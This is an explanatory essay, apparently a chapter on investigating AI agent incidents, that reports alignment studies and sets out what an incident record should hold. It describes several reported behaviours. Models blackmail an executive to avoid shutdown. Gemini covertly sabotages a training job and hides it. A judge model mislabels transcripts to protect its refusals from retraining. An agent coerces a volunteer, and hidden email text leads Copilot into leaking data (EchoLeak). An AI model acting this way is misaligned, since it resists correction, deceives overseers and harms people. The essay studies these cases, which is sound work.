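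In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. According to Salib, the researchers made each model the email agent of a fictional company. In some versions it had a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. Its emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut it down and replace it, and was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's and whether it faced replacement.

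When both were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). Blackmail also occurred when the replacement shared the model's goals.

In a separate test, the model faced no threat, but its goal conflicted with the company's new direction. An apparent competitor who shared the model's goal asked for confidential plans, and all 16 models leaked them in at least some runs. Rates ranged from 4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for GPT-4o to 99% or 100% for several others.

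The control runs contained neither trigger. No model blackmailed anyone in them, and the only leak was one by Llama 4 Maverick. This comparison is the study's best evidence, because if the models had misunderstood their jobs or liked sending threatening emails, some of them should have sent such emails in the controls too. Salib concludes that the harmful acts were purposeful "in the behaviorist sense of the word", meaning that the models' behavior followed the incentives. The results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the models resented Kyle.

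The scenarios were also highly artificial, and the researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm." In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, which discouraged the model from trying persuasion. In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived," Kyle was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and models canceled the emergency alert in about 60% of runs on average.

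Critics argued that a model could recognize the blackmail scenario as fiction designed to make blackmail attractive, so its choice would be weak evidence of how it would act in a real office. One critic removed the details that seemed least realistic, and Claude Opus 4 still didn't behave consistently well. Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes a report that Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. This suggests that the tests may underestimate the danger, but the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random. A model that goes along with the story may be more likely both to call it real and to carry out the blackmail.

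Another objection is that research on AI scheming resembles the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied heavily on anecdotes and attracted wishful interpretation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes this comparison, but it doesn't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the blackmail exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people," which helps to explain why the researchers chose an affair and a threat. That aim is a reason to be careful about the headline percentages, but it doesn't account for the difference between the test and control runs.

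### What newer models do

Anthropic later investigated why its own models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behavior to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They think that when Claude was given an unfamiliar task with tools, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. Misbehavior was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. On this account, the model was neither aggrieved nor mistaken about the facts, but Kyle would still have received the blackmail email.

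Training the model on similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the average rate of misbehavior in three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training examples also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in a blackmail test after training on similar scenarios, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Investigators should therefore find out whether a model's developer trained it on similar tests before using a clean test result as evidence of good character.

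Lynch and colleagues looked for other failures in models available in summer 2026. In one simulation, Gemini was working at Google DeepMind on a fictional project to remove a model's internal representations of its own mental states. According to messages in the workspace, Gemini had objected twice, and the project lead had then restricted its right to post. Gemini wrote that canceling the job would alert the team and that it should "intervene subtly." It replaced a file used by the training program with a file of zeros, so the program ran normally but removed nothing.

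The sequence of objection, sanction and covert action closely resembles the pattern in CERT's model of sabotage. But Gemini learned the whole history from messages it read during the session, rather than growing angry over months, so an investigator could find the possible trigger by reading the same messages.

Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 made one hidden change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 20 runs each. A model with no hidden changes in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14%. Several models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs. Open interference is still unauthorized, but a team can correct it much more easily. Lynch and colleagues looked for scenarios that would produce failures, partly by adjusting them against Gemini, so these counts can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also wrote in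 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

At least one similar case has occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent called MJ Rathbun, which published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. They interpret the attack as an attempt to coerce him into changing his mind. An investigator would want to see the owner's instructions to the agent before deciding that it had pursued its own goal.

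### What an agent's incident record should hold

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include training and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and whatever the agent read. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. They use "cognitive" without assuming that a model thinks like a person. Their list of information to keep, combined with NIST's questions about authorization, suggests the following record for a deletion at 23:40.

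| Part of the record | What to keep | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact model, surrounding software, settings and recent changes | Whether investigators can rerun the same agent |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and every message from the user | Whether anyone asked for the deletion |
| Inputs | Every file, email and web page the agent read, with its source | What information the agent had, and who supplied it |
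| Tool calls | Exact commands, replies, errors and times | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Permissions | Credentials used, their limits and how the agent got them | Whether it had authority for this deletion |
| Approvals | Who approved, when, and what they saw | Whether a person accepted this particular act |

The reasoning trace belongs in the record too, despite its limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting a version without private details in the incident report and keeping the full logs for investigators. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to keep nothing for some approved customers. If a department first notices a missing directory after six weeks, the developer's copy may be gone, so the company using the agent needs its own.

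Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require some of this logging, because high-risk AI systems will have to record events automatically. The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force on July 27 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028. An agent that tidies an office's shared files probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so its owner may never have a legal duty to keep these logs.

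### Separating four explanations

Suppose an agent deleted the directory at 23:40 and the record rules out an outsider using its token. Four explanations remain, and the record can help investigators decide which to test first.

| Explanation | What the record would contain | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Bad instruction | A user or operator asked for the deletion or waived the check | Correct the instruction |
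| Injected instruction | An email, file or web page from someone without authority told the agent to delete it | Remove that text |
| Model error | A proper request, and signs that the agent misread the target | State the misread fact plainly |
| Pursued goal | Correct facts, a deletion the task didn't need, and perhaps concealment | Change only what the deletion would achieve |

A bad instruction may not fully explain what an agent did. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a company founder called Marcus told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy a spreadsheet by removing a $35,000 transfer to himself. The model did so, although it had already opened a file in which a lawyer told Marcus not to send investors any figures without approval. The request makes Marcus the main culprit, but in another run GPT-5.5 recognized that the figures would mislead investors and refused to send them. The company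 would need to deal with Marcus and find out why the agent's behavior varied.

An injected instruction can deceive an AI agent, much as a caller posing as a head of department can deceive an employee. Researchers showed in 2025 that hidden text in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues point out that it isn't publicly known whether Copilot mistook the text for a user's request or recognized it as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace to tell. Without a record of each input's source, they might not even realize that the instruction came from outside.

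Model error and pursuit of a goal are harder to tell apart, because both can occur when the instruction was good. Lynch and colleagues showed how to do it in an experiment that asked models to judge whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the model being judged had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant." The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed only what they told the judge about how developers would use the label.

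Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of cases when a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, but in only 3.3% when a "compliant" label would have that effect. If the model had misunderstood the transcripts, its error rate would have been about the same in both conditions. The difference is strong evidence that it was choosing labels for their consequences, and its aim was to protect behavior it treated as ethical, not to hurt anyone.

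Another Claude model, Mythos Preview, was wrong in 85.6% of cases in the original version and 16.7% in the reversed one. When no consequence was stated, it was still wrong in 27.8% of cases, often because it treated an ethical refusal as obedience to some higher rule. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut its errors in the original version to 6.7%, but the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused. Unclear wording and the model's pursuit of a goal can therefore both contribute to the same wrong answer.

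To test why the agent deleted the directory, investigators could rerun the same task with the same files, changing only a message about what would happen if the directory survived. If the agent stopped deleting the directory once that no longer served a purpose outside the task, error would be a poor explanation. If it kept deleting the directory at the same rate, investigators should re-examine the directory's name, its path and the instructions for a possible source of error.
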